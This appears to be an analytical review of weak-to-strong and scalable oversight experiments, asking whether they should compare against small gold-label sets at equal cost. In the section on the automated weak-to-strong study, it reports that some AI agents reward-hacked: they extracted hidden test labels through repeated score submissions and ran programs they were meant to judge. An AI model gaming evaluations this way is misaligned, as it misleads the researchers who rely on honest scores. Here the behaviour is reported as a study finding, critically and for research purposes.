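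Li and colleagues also trained two small multilingual models on 208 gold examples, as many as the 15 and the 193 combined, and the better one reached an F1 of 52.1. This comparison uses the same number of human-checked examples but different models, so the gap mostly reflects how much more GPT-5.5 had already learned. Giving GPT-5.5 all 208 examples in its prompt would be a harder test.

### When machine labels add nothing

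In computer security, a better prompt was not enough. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) wanted to predict how attackers could use a newly reported software vulnerability. Analysts at MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of attack techniques, had labelled 1,207 vulnerabilities by hand. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy trained a small classifier on most of these and tested whether they could extend the set with labels from a language model.

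They first checked candidate labellers against the experts. On 30 vulnerabilities, a more assertive prompt improved the F1 score of a 35-billion-parameter model by 0.02, while switching to a 122-billion-parameter model improved it by 0.13, to 0.465. The larger model scored only 0.392 on the full test set of 121, so the check on 30 gold labels had overestimated its F1 score by about 0.07.

The next table shows how adding the language model's labels to the training data affected the classifier. Recall@5 is the share of the experts' techniques that appear among the classifier's first five suggestions. Macro-averaged F1 better reflects performance on rare techniques.

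| Training data | Recall@5 | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 243 gold | 0.556 | 0.114 |
| 972 gold | 0.673 | 0.177 |
| 972 gold and 297 machine | 0.655 | 0.169 |
| 972 gold and 984 machine | 0.651 | 0.151 |

Adding gold labels helped throughout the range, and the last 250 or so raised recall@5 by 0.017. The machine labels brought no reliable gain, and adding 984 of them clearly hurt performance on rare techniques, so they would not have been worth using even if they were free.

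Bonhomme and Dulaunoy attribute the result to the language model being no better at the task than the classifier trained on its labels. The classifier trained on gold labels alone already agreed with the experts slightly better than the language model did, at 0.407 compared with 0.392. The language model's mistakes also seem to fall mostly on the rare techniques, where the classifier most needed improvement. Pooling the two kinds of label may have made the result worse, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

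The experiment nearly led to the wrong conclusion twice. In a single run, adding 297 machine labels appeared to do harm, lowering recall@5 from 0.683 to 0.633. Over five runs of each version, the machine labels appeared to help, raising recall@5 from 0.641 to 0.670. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy repeated the comparison, recall@5 stayed at 0.670 with the mixed labels but was 0.682 with gold labels alone.

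The cause was how they chose when to stop training. They had saved 40 versions of the model during each run and reported the one that scored highest on 119 test examples, so each published figure was the maximum of 40 noisy measurements. Three runs with identical settings had given 0.636, 0.683 and 0.685. The figures in the table come from later runs that used separate validation data, taken from the gold training set.

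The hate-speech study tested the effect of labeller accuracy more directly, by replacing LLaMA with two other models. The last two columns give the gain in AUC from adding the labeller's labels to randomly chosen human ones:

| Labeller | Labeller's own AUC | Gain with 200 human labels | Gain with 2,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.873 | 0.113 | 0.016 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.874 | 0.100 | 0.008 |
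| OLMo-1B | 0.654 | 0.032 | −0.003 |

OLMo-1B was wrong on 41% of its confident labels, but it still helped a little when human labels were scarce. With OLMo-1B, a mixture needed only 200 to 400 human labels to beat the best label-free method, fewer than with LLaMA, because the label-free methods performed worse. An early crossover can therefore come from a bad labeller as easily as from valuable human labels.

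In both studies, machine labels were worth having if they contained information that the classifier had not yet learned from its gold labels. Xu and colleagues' validation check tests for this, and it suits small classifiers like these.

### When the data change

The gold labels in these experiments usually come from the same source as the test data. *Self-Train, Then Buy* includes an exception, HatEval, whose official test set differs from its training set in how often posts with certain hashtags and words count as hateful. LLaMA scored 0.763 on this test set. BERT trained on LLaMA's labels and 2,000 human labels from the training set scored 0.657 and 0.683 in the two pairings, and it scored below LLaMA at every budget.

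The experimenters tested only one way of choosing which human labels to buy, so another might have done better. But those labels were correct by the dataset's own standard, and the classifier probably learned associations with particular words that no longer held. LLaMA had not trained on the purchased labels, so it was less exposed to this problem. Buying human labels is the better choice only if the labelled examples resemble the cases the classifier will face.

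*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) found weak evidence of the same pattern in a system that matches company accounts to accounting rules. It compared 1,616 human labels with 4,930 labels on which three language models all agreed. Human labels gave higher scores on regulations that appeared in training (7.8% against 5.7% with one of the two models tested), while machine labels gave higher scores on regulations that did not (48% against 32%). The confidence intervals overlap in every comparison. The machine-labelled set was also three times as large, which may explain its advantage on unseen regulations.

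### Ten per cent of the labels in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each question several times, and a program rewards the attempts whose final answer matches a reference answer, which is the gold label. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DE-Venus*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult mathematics questions and kept the reference answers for only 10% of them. For the other 90%, the reward came from the model's own attempts.

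The simplest way to label an unlabelled question is to treat the model's most common answer as correct. GeoMin, the most successful method in the study, adds a filter. It records the model's internal activity during correct and incorrect attempts at the labelled questions, then checks which kind the activity on an unlabelled question more closely resembles. If the activity behind the majority answer does not resemble that of correct attempts, the question has little or no influence on training.

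| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, best method | 42.7% | 67.0% |
| 10% of labels, GeoMin | 47.9% | 69.5% |
| All labels | 46.7% | 69.0% |

GeoMin did slightly better than full supervision with a tenth of the labels. If the result holds on other tasks, labelling every question would often waste money. But GeoMin was the best of seven methods, and TraPO, the next one that Yang and colleagues single out, reached 43.8% on mathematics, about 3 points below full supervision.

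Full supervision costs ten times as much in labels, so this is not an equal-cost test. A developer who can afford only 10% of the labels needs to compare GeoMin with ordinary reinforcement learning on that 10% alone, which the published comparison omits. Without that result, readers cannot tell how much of the 47.9% comes from the unlabelled questions and how much a small set of gold labels would have achieved alone.

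A commercial test in the same work does hold the labels fixed. The task was to predict the right range for a loan customer's credit limit, with 500 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Yang and colleagues report accuracy relative to training on the 500 labels alone, which they set to 100. Adding the unlabelled cases with majority answers as labels lowered accuracy to 97, as did rewarding the model for confidence. GeoMin raised it to 114. TraPO, which keeps unlabelled cases whose majority answers develop during training as those of labelled cases do, raised it to 111.

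All four methods had the same extra data, so the difference in their results comes from how they handled the model's mistakes. A majority vote rewards any mistake that the model makes consistently, whereas GeoMin and TraPO could use the 500 gold labels to recognise some of these mistakes. The size of the benefit is hard to judge because the company's actual accuracy is confidential. A score of 114 could mean an accuracy of 57% instead of 50%, or 91% instead of 80%.

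## Whether gold labels can be bought for the tasks oversight is meant for

An equal-cost comparison assumes that somebody can supply gold labels, but perhaps nobody can for the tasks that weak-to-strong experiments are meant to represent. If a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of code, people may be unable to tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues acknowledge that developers will have no ground truth for such tasks, and that their experiments use it only "for scientific and evaluation purposes". On this view, researchers can train on ground truth to measure the strong ceiling, but developers could never train that way for the real tasks.

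If nobody can produce gold labels for a task, their price in the budget equation is infinite, and any budget buys zero of them. An experiment showing that $500 of gold labels beat $500 of weak ones then doesn't help the developer choose, because the developer can't buy gold labels for that task.

This argument covers only part of the experiments' purpose. Burns and colleagues also expect success to be useful before superhuman models exist, because aligning a model like GPT-4 with only weak human supervision would be more convenient. Gold labels can be bought in that case, so an equal-cost comparison would show whether weak supervision is also cheaper.

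### Judgements that take too long

Gold labels may also remain available for much of the work done by very capable models. Suppose an AI agent fixes a bug and submits the change for approval. A reviewer has to decide how good the change is and whether it opens a security hole, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix. A competent engineer could usually decide, given a day to read the surrounding code, the new tests and the record of what the agent did. But the agent submits hundreds of changes, and nobody can spend a day on each.

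On this view, scalable oversight mainly serves to get better judgements from a given amount of human time, and the constraint is the budget per action. Some actions may be so subtle that judging one would use up a project's entire budget, which in practice is no different from being impossible to judge. The distinction between too expensive and impossible matters for earlier systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. A project's entire budget would probably be enough to identify any one of their dangerous actions, but the few minutes available per action might not be.

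Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of reviewing time and 10,000 code changes. Reviewers can spend six minutes on every change, or they can spend ten hours, 100 times as long, on each of 100 changes. If stronger models learn from fewer examples, the best plan may be to buy a few very expensive labels, far fewer than developers buy now.

The evidence from Mallen and Belrose is mixed. At a price ratio of 100, weak labels helped Llama-3 8B a lot on small budgets, so the six-minute reviews would be the better choice, but GPT-4o-mini needed only ten gold labels on a different task. Reinforcement learning may need many more labels than either, because a reward carries very little information about what the model should have done.

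The number of labels also affects how good each one can be. If 100 are enough, several experts can check every label. If the task takes a million, the developer has to delegate the labelling, which means training annotators, checking their work and guarding against deliberate errors.

Developers can fix a shortage of labels with money more easily than they can fix a delay. If each judgement takes ten hours, doubling the number of reviewers doubles the number of judgements but doesn't make any of them arrive sooner. An agent waiting for approval is idle for those ten hours, and a model that trains continuously on its own recent behaviour learns less well from feedback on an older version of itself. The budget equation doesn't include these effects of delay. Delay matters much less if the developer buys the labels in advance to train an automatic reviewer, which can then respond at once.

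### Which baseline is fair for which task

The fair baseline depends on which gold labels the developer could get:

| Gold labels | Example | Fair baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive but available | Does this code change open a security hole? | Gold labels for the same task, at equal cost |
| Available only for easier cases | Is this huge program safe, if reviewers can check only short ones? | Gold labels for the easier cases, at equal cost |
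| Unavailable | Is an AI system breaking the law in a way no person would notice? | The strong model without labels |

Where gold labels are merely expensive, there is no good reason to leave out gold-only training, even if their exact price is uncertain.

Where people can judge only easier cases, the gold-only method should be trained on those and tested on the hard ones. Burns and colleagues call this problem easy-to-hard generalisation. Weak labels can cover the hard cases, so the choice is between correct answers to easier questions and unreliable answers to the hard ones. The gold labels may also cost much less here than labels for hard cases would, because easier cases, such as short programs, take less time to check.

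If no gold labels exist for a task, weak labels have to beat the model's performance without labels. Experiments use a stand-in task that does have gold labels, and a gold-only run is still worth including to check that task. If ten gold labels take the strong model to its ceiling, the model already had the ability and the labels only had to bring it out. Success with weak labels on that task is then poor evidence about abilities that are harder to bring out, as Burns and colleagues think superhuman knowledge might be.

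They also warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, which would make a human supervisor's mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. Today's experiments would then overstate how well weak labels work in the real case, without doing the same for gold labels.

A developer can find out which row of the table a task belongs to by paying for much longer reviews of a few cases. If independent reviewers converge as they get more time, gold labels exist and cost as much as that time. If they still disagree after a week, spending more on each label may not help.

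### Training on easier cases

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when gold labels are available only for an easier task. Every method used a pretrained Llama 3.1 model and unlabelled examples of the target task. Some also used labelled examples of a far easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, which a program can label at almost no cost. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, on these easy labels and applied it to the harder task. They compared it with label-free prompts and probes, and with methods that combined easy labels and unlabelled data.

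Earlier tests had mostly used tidy datasets, so Canavan and colleagues made the conditions less favourable in three ways, one of which was to add a feature that might be more salient to the model than truth. Extra punctuation in a maths solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. Adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions had a much larger effect. A probe trained on correct labels for easy number comparisons still classified the political statements by political leaning instead of truth, as did nearly all the label-free methods.

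The easy labels were much more useful when the unlabelled data were unbalanced. In the test on malicious computer commands, nearly all the unlabelled examples were safe, which worsened the results of the methods trained on them. The probe trained on easy labels did not use those examples. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with at most 0.75 for the methods that did use them. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67, so this approach may depend on having a strong model.

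The last condition in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no right answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. The paper measured how much of the spread in a method's scores came from the maths. This share would be 50% if the method treated both kinds of statement alike, and close to 100% if it was confident only about the maths. No method without gold labels for the task reached 60%, although some had an AUC above 0.8 on the maths itself. According to the paper's summary, one label-free prompting method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

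Combining easy labels with label-free training sometimes helped, but no combination worked reliably across the tests. The study included no fine-tuning and no weak labels, so it can't show whether a weak-to-strong student would have done better. Its easy task, comparing numbers, was also very different from the hard ones. A developer worried about large programs would buy labels for short programs instead, and those labels might transfer better.

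The label-free results are also slightly inflated. A label-free probe can separate two groups of statements without indicating which group is true, and the researchers chose whichever direction gave the higher AUC. They also chose which layer of the model to read based on performance on the original maths task. A developer would need gold labels for both choices, though only a few for choosing the direction.

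Other evidence on learning from easier cases is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that language models generalise only to a limited extent from easy tasks to hard ones, or from hard to easy. It lists more hopeful earlier results, including a 2024 finding that easy training data did almost as well as hard data on a hard test. Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of "hard". The 2025 paper ranks tasks by how difficult they are for models, but the price of labels depends on how difficult the tasks are for people.

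### How reliable expert labels are

Even when experts are willing to answer, their answers may not be reliable enough to count as ground truth. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts. They offered $500,000 in prizes, an average of $200 per question in the final set, not counting reviewers' time. Reviewers with graduate degrees checked the submissions, but they didn't have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. These gold labels were therefore subject to the same limit on time per item that makes oversight difficult.

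The organisers later had experts audit two samples of 300 questions, and revised or removed doubtful questions between the audits. They estimated a final disagreement rate of 15.4%. The rate was about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, but would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. Sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. A second opinion and a reply from the question's author can therefore greatly change the apparent error rate, and both add to the price of a label.

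Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The share of wrong answers could be lower than the 73% of questions they did not accept as they stood, because they also rejected questions for ambiguous wording, missing information and notation errors, and left questions unsettled when they lacked the expertise to judge them. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

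Phan and colleagues' selection method probably made errors more common. They kept only questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter. About 13,000 of the more than 70,000 logged submission attempts passed it and went on to human review. If each attempt were a separate question, 3% had wrong official answers, and all of those passed, about 2,100 of the questions sent to review, or 16%, would be faulty.

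The same thing can happen to a developer who buys gold labels where the model disagrees with the weak ones, or who looks for gold labels that contradict the model. Some of the apparent corrections will be the expert's mistakes. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or its answer, so when a model confidently contradicts a gold label, there is good reason to check the label again before training on it.

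Psychiatry is a harder case because experts may still disagree after more checking. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists use the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters agree and near 0 when their ratings have little in common, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually want as a minimum. Agreement was lowest on replies about suicide and self-harm, where developers most need reliable labels.

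If these disagreements were random, paying more raters and averaging their scores would remove them. If the figures are treated as the reliability of one rater, the standard formula gives about 10 psychiatrists per reply to reach a reliability of 0.8 on the best factor, and about 40 on the worst. But Jafari and colleagues found consistent differences between the raters, up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave most weight to cultural background. An average over more raters would be more stable, but perhaps a compromise that none of them would endorse. With only three raters, the study can't show how common this is, but it shows that qualified experts can disagree for reasons that more labels won't remove.

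A single expert can be inconsistent too. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the person whose labels served as the reference graded the visibility in 232 images in May 2025 and again in August, and changed 54% of the exact grades. The division into good and poor stayed the same for 89% of the images that got a visibility grade both times. When exact judgements are this unstable, a developer can buy coarser labels and test the model on the coarser question.

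Doubts about labels are easily lost once a dataset is in use. *Position* (2026) gives the example of a well-known mushroom dataset, based on a field guide, that labels every species edible or poisonous. The edibility of some species was unknown, and the dataset doesn't record which ones. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes gold labels as a proxy for the truth and notes that annotation teams often use agreement among annotators as a further proxy. Agreement is easy to calculate, but experts who all make the same mistake will still agree.

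### What errors in the gold labels do to the comparison

Random errors in the gold training labels make them worth less. If a share ε of them is wrong and a share e of the weak labels is wrong, the earlier formula becomes

weak labels per gold label = ((1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2e))²

If 15% of the gold labels are wrong, each is worth about 3.1 weak labels with 70% accuracy instead of 6.25, so weak labels become the better purchase once a gold label costs more than about 3.1 times as much as a weak one.

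Random errors in the test labels make differences between methods harder to detect. On a yes-or-no task where a fraction ε of the test labels are wrong, a model with true accuracy A has a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)A. When ε is 15%, a perfect model scores only 85%, and a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.5, which takes about twice as many test examples to detect. PGR doesn't change on average, because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor.

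Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can reverse the result. Suppose that experts always misjudge one type of case, which makes up 100 of 1,000 test examples, and that the same experts label the gold training set. A gold-trained model learns their mistake. A model trained on weak labels from another source mostly avoids it but is less accurate elsewhere:

| | Gold-trained | Weak-trained |
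|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 100 cases experts misjudge | 0 | 80 |
| Correct on the other 900 | 810 | 765 |
| True accuracy | 81.0% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy measured with the experts' labels | 91.0% | 78.5% |

The weak-trained model is 3.5 points better, but it scores 12.5 points lower on the test. This bias should be smaller in the standard weak-to-strong experiment, because the supervisor also learned from the gold labels and may pass on the same mistakes.

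An experimenter can look for this problem by having different experts label part of the test set. If the gold-trained model's lead shrinks on those labels, some of that lead came from learning the first experts' habits. A better test uses evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For code, a working attack proves that a security hole exists, although failing to find an attack doesn't prove that the code is safe.

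## What published oversight experiments compare against

Errors in gold labels matter only to experiments that compare gold labels with weak ones, and several recent oversight experiments do not make that comparison at equal cost. The nine studies in the table all train or prompt a strong model with help from a weaker source of supervision. The first is the 2023 OpenAI study that set the standard design. The next six, from 2025 and 2026, came up in searches for work on supervising strong models with weak ones, and the table lists the baselines from their main experiments. The last two are included as contrasts because they have a small gold set.

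Two of the nine papers are new here. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a weak model criticise a strong model's answers instead of labelling them. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) collects the mistakes of small models and shows them to a large one as warnings.

| Study | Weak supervision | Gold labels used | Baselines | Small gold set at equal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
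| Burns and colleagues | Labels from small GPT models | Supervisor's half of the data, ceiling | Other training methods, prompts, ceiling | No, but a prompt with five gold examples |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Labels from GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B | Supervisor's half, ceiling, a second dataset | Six weak-label methods, ceiling | No |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | Labels from one or several small models | Supervisors' training data, ceiling | Up to seven weak-label methods, ceiling | No |
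| Le and colleagues | Preference labels from a 1B or 1.7B model | Supervisor's half, ceiling | Three weak-label methods, ceiling | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Critiques from a small model | Correct answers, used to filter critiques | The strong model before training | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Small models' mistakes | Answers to about 15,000 questions | Prompts, repeated sampling, a model as judge | No, but prompts with one to five gold examples |
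| Wen and colleagues, automated study | Labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Ceiling, labels behind every test score | Five tuned methods, ceiling | No |
| Dong and colleagues | Labels from a small model | Supervisor's small gold set, ceiling | Strong model trained on the supervisor's gold set | Yes, if weak labels add no further cost |
| Mallen and Belrose | Labels from a small Qwen model | Varied with the budget | Gold-only, weak-only and mixed training | Yes, at three prices |

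None of the first seven studies reports a gold-only baseline at equal cost, and five have no small gold set at all. This doesn't show how common the omission is, because the seven aren't a random sample. Even if they were, finding none in seven would be compatible with about a third of all studies including the baseline.

### Gold labels outside the comparison

All seven studies use gold labels somewhere, and some use them inside the method itself. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the strong model learns to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. When the predicted probability is at least 80%, the model trains on its own answer instead of the weak label. The researchers taught it to make this prediction by checking its answers to a separate set of science questions against gold labels, which the six rival methods did not get. The step helped only slightly on SciQ,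 another set of science questions, where the full method reached 90.6% and a version without the step reached 89.9%.

Jin and colleagues depend much more on gold answers. Their weak critic only has to suggest a useful direction for revising an answer, which is easier than answering the question. But before training, they discard every critique that did not lead the strong model to a correct answer, and they need the gold answers to check this. In their reasoning experiment, they had gold answers to 129 graduate-level science questions. A developer could train the strong model directly on those answers, but the study does not include that run.

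The same experiment used more gold labels, for 121 other questions, to pick the result. On these questions, the strong model's average accuracy was 38.2% before training, peaked at 42.7% after the sixth of ten rounds, and fell to 39.3% after the last. The best figure for how often at least one of eight attempts was correct, 76.9%, comes from the last round, so the two headline results come from different versions of the model. A developer who wanted to stop at the best round would need these labels too.

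A label-free baseline is also missing. Jin and colleagues had the strong model answer, read a weak critique and revise, without any training. On an instruction-following test, at least one of 16 attempts succeeded for 77.8% of the prompts without critiques and 90.8% with them. When they deliberately reused a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, wherever such a critique existed, the figure was still 88.0%. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a second try. A run in which the model revises its answer with no critique would show whether it does, and would need no labels.

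*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* uses 70% of the new data to train the student and a separate 10% to choose settings. It does not specify whether the 10% had gold or weak labels. If the labels were gold, they numbered a seventh of those used to train the ceiling model, and the strong model could have been trained on them. The result might have been very different from the student's. On wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, the supervisor scored 43.8%, the new method with three supervisors 52.8% and the ceiling 94.8%, so training on the small gold set could have beaten the new method by up to 42 points.

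### Five gold examples against 15,000

Wu and colleagues report results with a few gold labels, and these change how their main result looks. Small models first answered about 15,000 mathematics questions from two public training sets. The experimenters checked the answers against the correct ones and kept the mistakes, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a critique of each. The large model then received up to five of these critiques before each new question.

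On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.2% with no examples in its prompt and 84.0% with the critiques. With one, three and five correctly solved examples, it scored 70.0%, 75.4% and 80.5%. Five examples therefore raised its score by 17.3 points, compared with 20.8 for the critiques. The pattern was the same for the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, which gained 13.2 points from five examples and 17.1 from the critiques.

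If a correct answer costs $1, the five examples cost $5 and the answers behind the critiques cost about $15,000. A solved example with its reasoning costs more than an answer alone, but almost certainly not 3,000 times as much. The study stopped at five examples while accuracy was still rising. The last two added 5 points, so ten or twenty might have matched the critiques.

Wu and colleagues paid nothing for the 15,000 answers because they were already public, and the critiques can be reused for many later questions. The method may be worthwhile for someone who already owns such a dataset, but anyone who has to pay for the answers should first try a longer prompt, or fine-tune the large model on the answers.

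### The automated weak-to-strong study

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* announced the best-known recent result in April 2026, a search by AI agents that raised the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong model. They chose this pair because the gap between the models was large, the weak one did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

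There were three tasks, all with two possible answers and each with a second, less familiar test:

| Task | Training data and first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better chat reply | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Checking answers to mathematics problems | DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 |
| Checking computer programs | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

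The researchers tuned five baselines:

1. Training on all the weak labels.
2. Training only on weak labels about which the supervisor was confident.
3. Label-free elicitation, starting from the strong model's own answers.
4. Training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge.
5. Asking the strong model directly, with a carefully optimised prompt.

Most of these baselines had a PGR of around 0.2, and the 0.23 was the best the researchers reached on the chat task with the first four. None of the five uses a small gold set for training or in a prompt. The third and fifth use no weak labels either, so the study at least has a label-free comparison.

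The nine agents that reached 0.97 on the same task were copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and worked for 800 hours in total. Each was given a different starting direction, such as reweighting the data, and they shared code and findings. When they weren't given separate directions, they soon converged on similar ideas but still achieved almost three times the human figure.

The agents' methods got much of their performance from the strong model itself. One of them, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the model's internal activity for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. The search needs no labels, but it doesn't identify which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. A few gold labels could be used to make that choice instead. If the direction sorts 80% of pairs correctly, a majority vote of 11 gold labels picks the correct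 end about 99% of the time. The method also uses the weak labels to decide which examples to train on, and measuring how much that adds would require a run without them.

The results on other tasks were mixed. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programs, the latter about double the human baseline. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programs, where the strong model's answers were less reliable. The researchers allowed some retuning for each new task and warn that methods can score well on these two tasks by exploiting patterns in the data.

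The test on Claude Sonnet 4 used a method that combines weak labels with the strong model's own preferences. It asks the strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how far to trust each weak label, calculates the probability that each reply is better, and trains on these probabilities. Accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the method that reached 0.97 apparently was not tested in production. They attribute the failure to the model's preferences, which were not strong enough to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for them would help.

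### Scores as a source of gold labels

The agents never saw the gold labels, but they could request any number of PGR scores, each of which gave some information about those labels. In a test with 1,000 examples and a 10-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, an agent that changes one prediction and resubmits will see the PGR rise by 0.01 if the new prediction is right and fall by 0.01 if it is wrong. Each extra submission can therefore reveal one gold label with certainty.

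Wen and colleagues found that some agents extracted the labels for the five test examples about which they were least certain. Other agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

Disqualification can't stop an honest search from using the information in its scores. An agent that tries 100 methods and keeps the best has used the gold labels to choose, just as a developer does with a validation set. Choosing the highest score also inflates the result. If a model is right 75% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the scores of 100 equally good methods varied independently by that much, the top scorer would appear about 3.4 points better than it is. With a 10-point gap,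 that adds 0.34 to the PGR. The real inflation should be smaller because all the methods face the same examples and make many of the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues say that their test set was essentially a validation set.

Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the abuses only when the limit was very tight, at about ten across hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully.

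To score methods on a test set, a developer has to pay for labels on the whole set, however little of that information reaches the final method. A fair gold-only baseline therefore gets the same labels. The experimenters could fine-tune Qwen3-4B on some of them, use the rest to choose settings, and compare the result with the agents' method on examples that neither had used. If the 4B model did nearly as well with a few hundred gold labels, the developer could buy those labels cheaply instead of using the more elaborate method the agents' search had found.

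The $18,000 spent on the search went mostly to computing, but it is a fixed cost of obtaining the method. The same money would buy about 27,000 human preference labels at the $0.67 per label in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Spreading the cost over many models would make it negligible if the method transfers, but the Sonnet 4 result suggests it may not.

Later work relies on scores even more openly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner have agents improve a model's results on several public safety benchmarks at once. The agents significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The method does not simulate a weak supervisor, and it needs the benchmark labels.

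### People who judge with help

Unlike weak-to-strong training, debate and similar schemes try to improve the label before anyone trains on it, by giving a non-expert better information. In the budget equation, this help raises a weak label's accuracy and its price, so a buyer needs to know both.

*A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization* describes an experiment in which two copies of GPT-4 debated a conclusion drawn from a text and a weaker language model judged the debate. Non-expert people also answered questions better after reading debates between expert models, and training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The obvious alternative is to pay someone to read the text and answer, which could cost less than paying them to read the debate if the text is short.

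Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that experiments on debate do not carry over to other forms of oversight, and that the field lacks a systematic way to compare them. To put different schemes on one scale, they propose the agent score difference, which measures how much a scheme favours telling the truth over deceiving the judge, and they try it on debate. A comparison at equal labelling cost would also have to account for the time each judgement takes, because a scheme with a slightly higher score may take ten times as long.

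Neither the review's account of the debate experiment nor the benchmark's abstract mentions the cost of a judgement. In their study of tutoring labels, He and colleagues came closer because they timed their experts, but they did not compare other uses of the same expert labels.

Some invented figures show why the price matters. Suppose an unaided non-expert is right 65% of the time and costs $1 per label, the same person with a debate to read is right 80% of the time and costs $3, and an expert is right 95% of the time and costs $20. The formula for random errors gives the value of each label relative to a perfect one:

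| Judge | Price | Relative value | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | $1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Non-expert after a debate | $3 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Expert | $20 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The debate is the best purchase here, but the expert would be better at a price below $6.75, and the unaided non-expert would be better if debate raised the price of a judgement above $4. Both comparisons depend on price as well as accuracy. The figures assume that errors are random, but a persuasive debater may mislead most judges about the same type of question.

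### Why the baseline is missing

One reason documented in the studies is the belief that gold labels will not exist for the tasks that matter. Jin and colleagues, for example, say that reliable labels may be unavailable in realistic oversight, and they contrast their method with training on ground truth. This explanation is limited because their filter needs the correct answers, and gold labels can be bought in many of the cases that oversight is meant to cover.

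There is also good evidence that experimenters follow convention. Le and colleagues report PGR "for comparability with prior W2S work", despite its extreme values, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* builds on OpenAI's code and default settings. The formula has spread to other subjects. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (2024) uses it with the same gold-trained ceiling, and *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) likewise compares image classifiers with a strong model trained on ground truth. This habit plausibly explains why the experiments leave out a price, though that is only an inference, based on the fact that the standard steps include a supervisor, a student and a ceiling but no price.

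The remaining explanations are all inferences. Public datasets come with their labels, so a researcher who uses 10,000 of them doesn't pay for them and has no reason to ask whether 500 would be enough. Any price ratio would also be somewhat arbitrary, and reviewers could object to 10 as easily as to 100. Comparing equal numbers of labels avoids that objection. Mallen and Belrose avoided the problem by using three prices, which required many more training runs.

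Some experiments may leave out a small gold set because it would do too well, but that can't explain the omission in general. On some benchmarks, a few gold labels take a strong model most of the way to its ceiling, as ten did for GPT-4o-mini on exam questions, so weak labels would add little. Llama-3 8B, however, did no better than guessing after training on 17 gold labels. In many experiments, then, the small gold set would have done worse than the weak labels, and reporting it would have made the weak labels look better.

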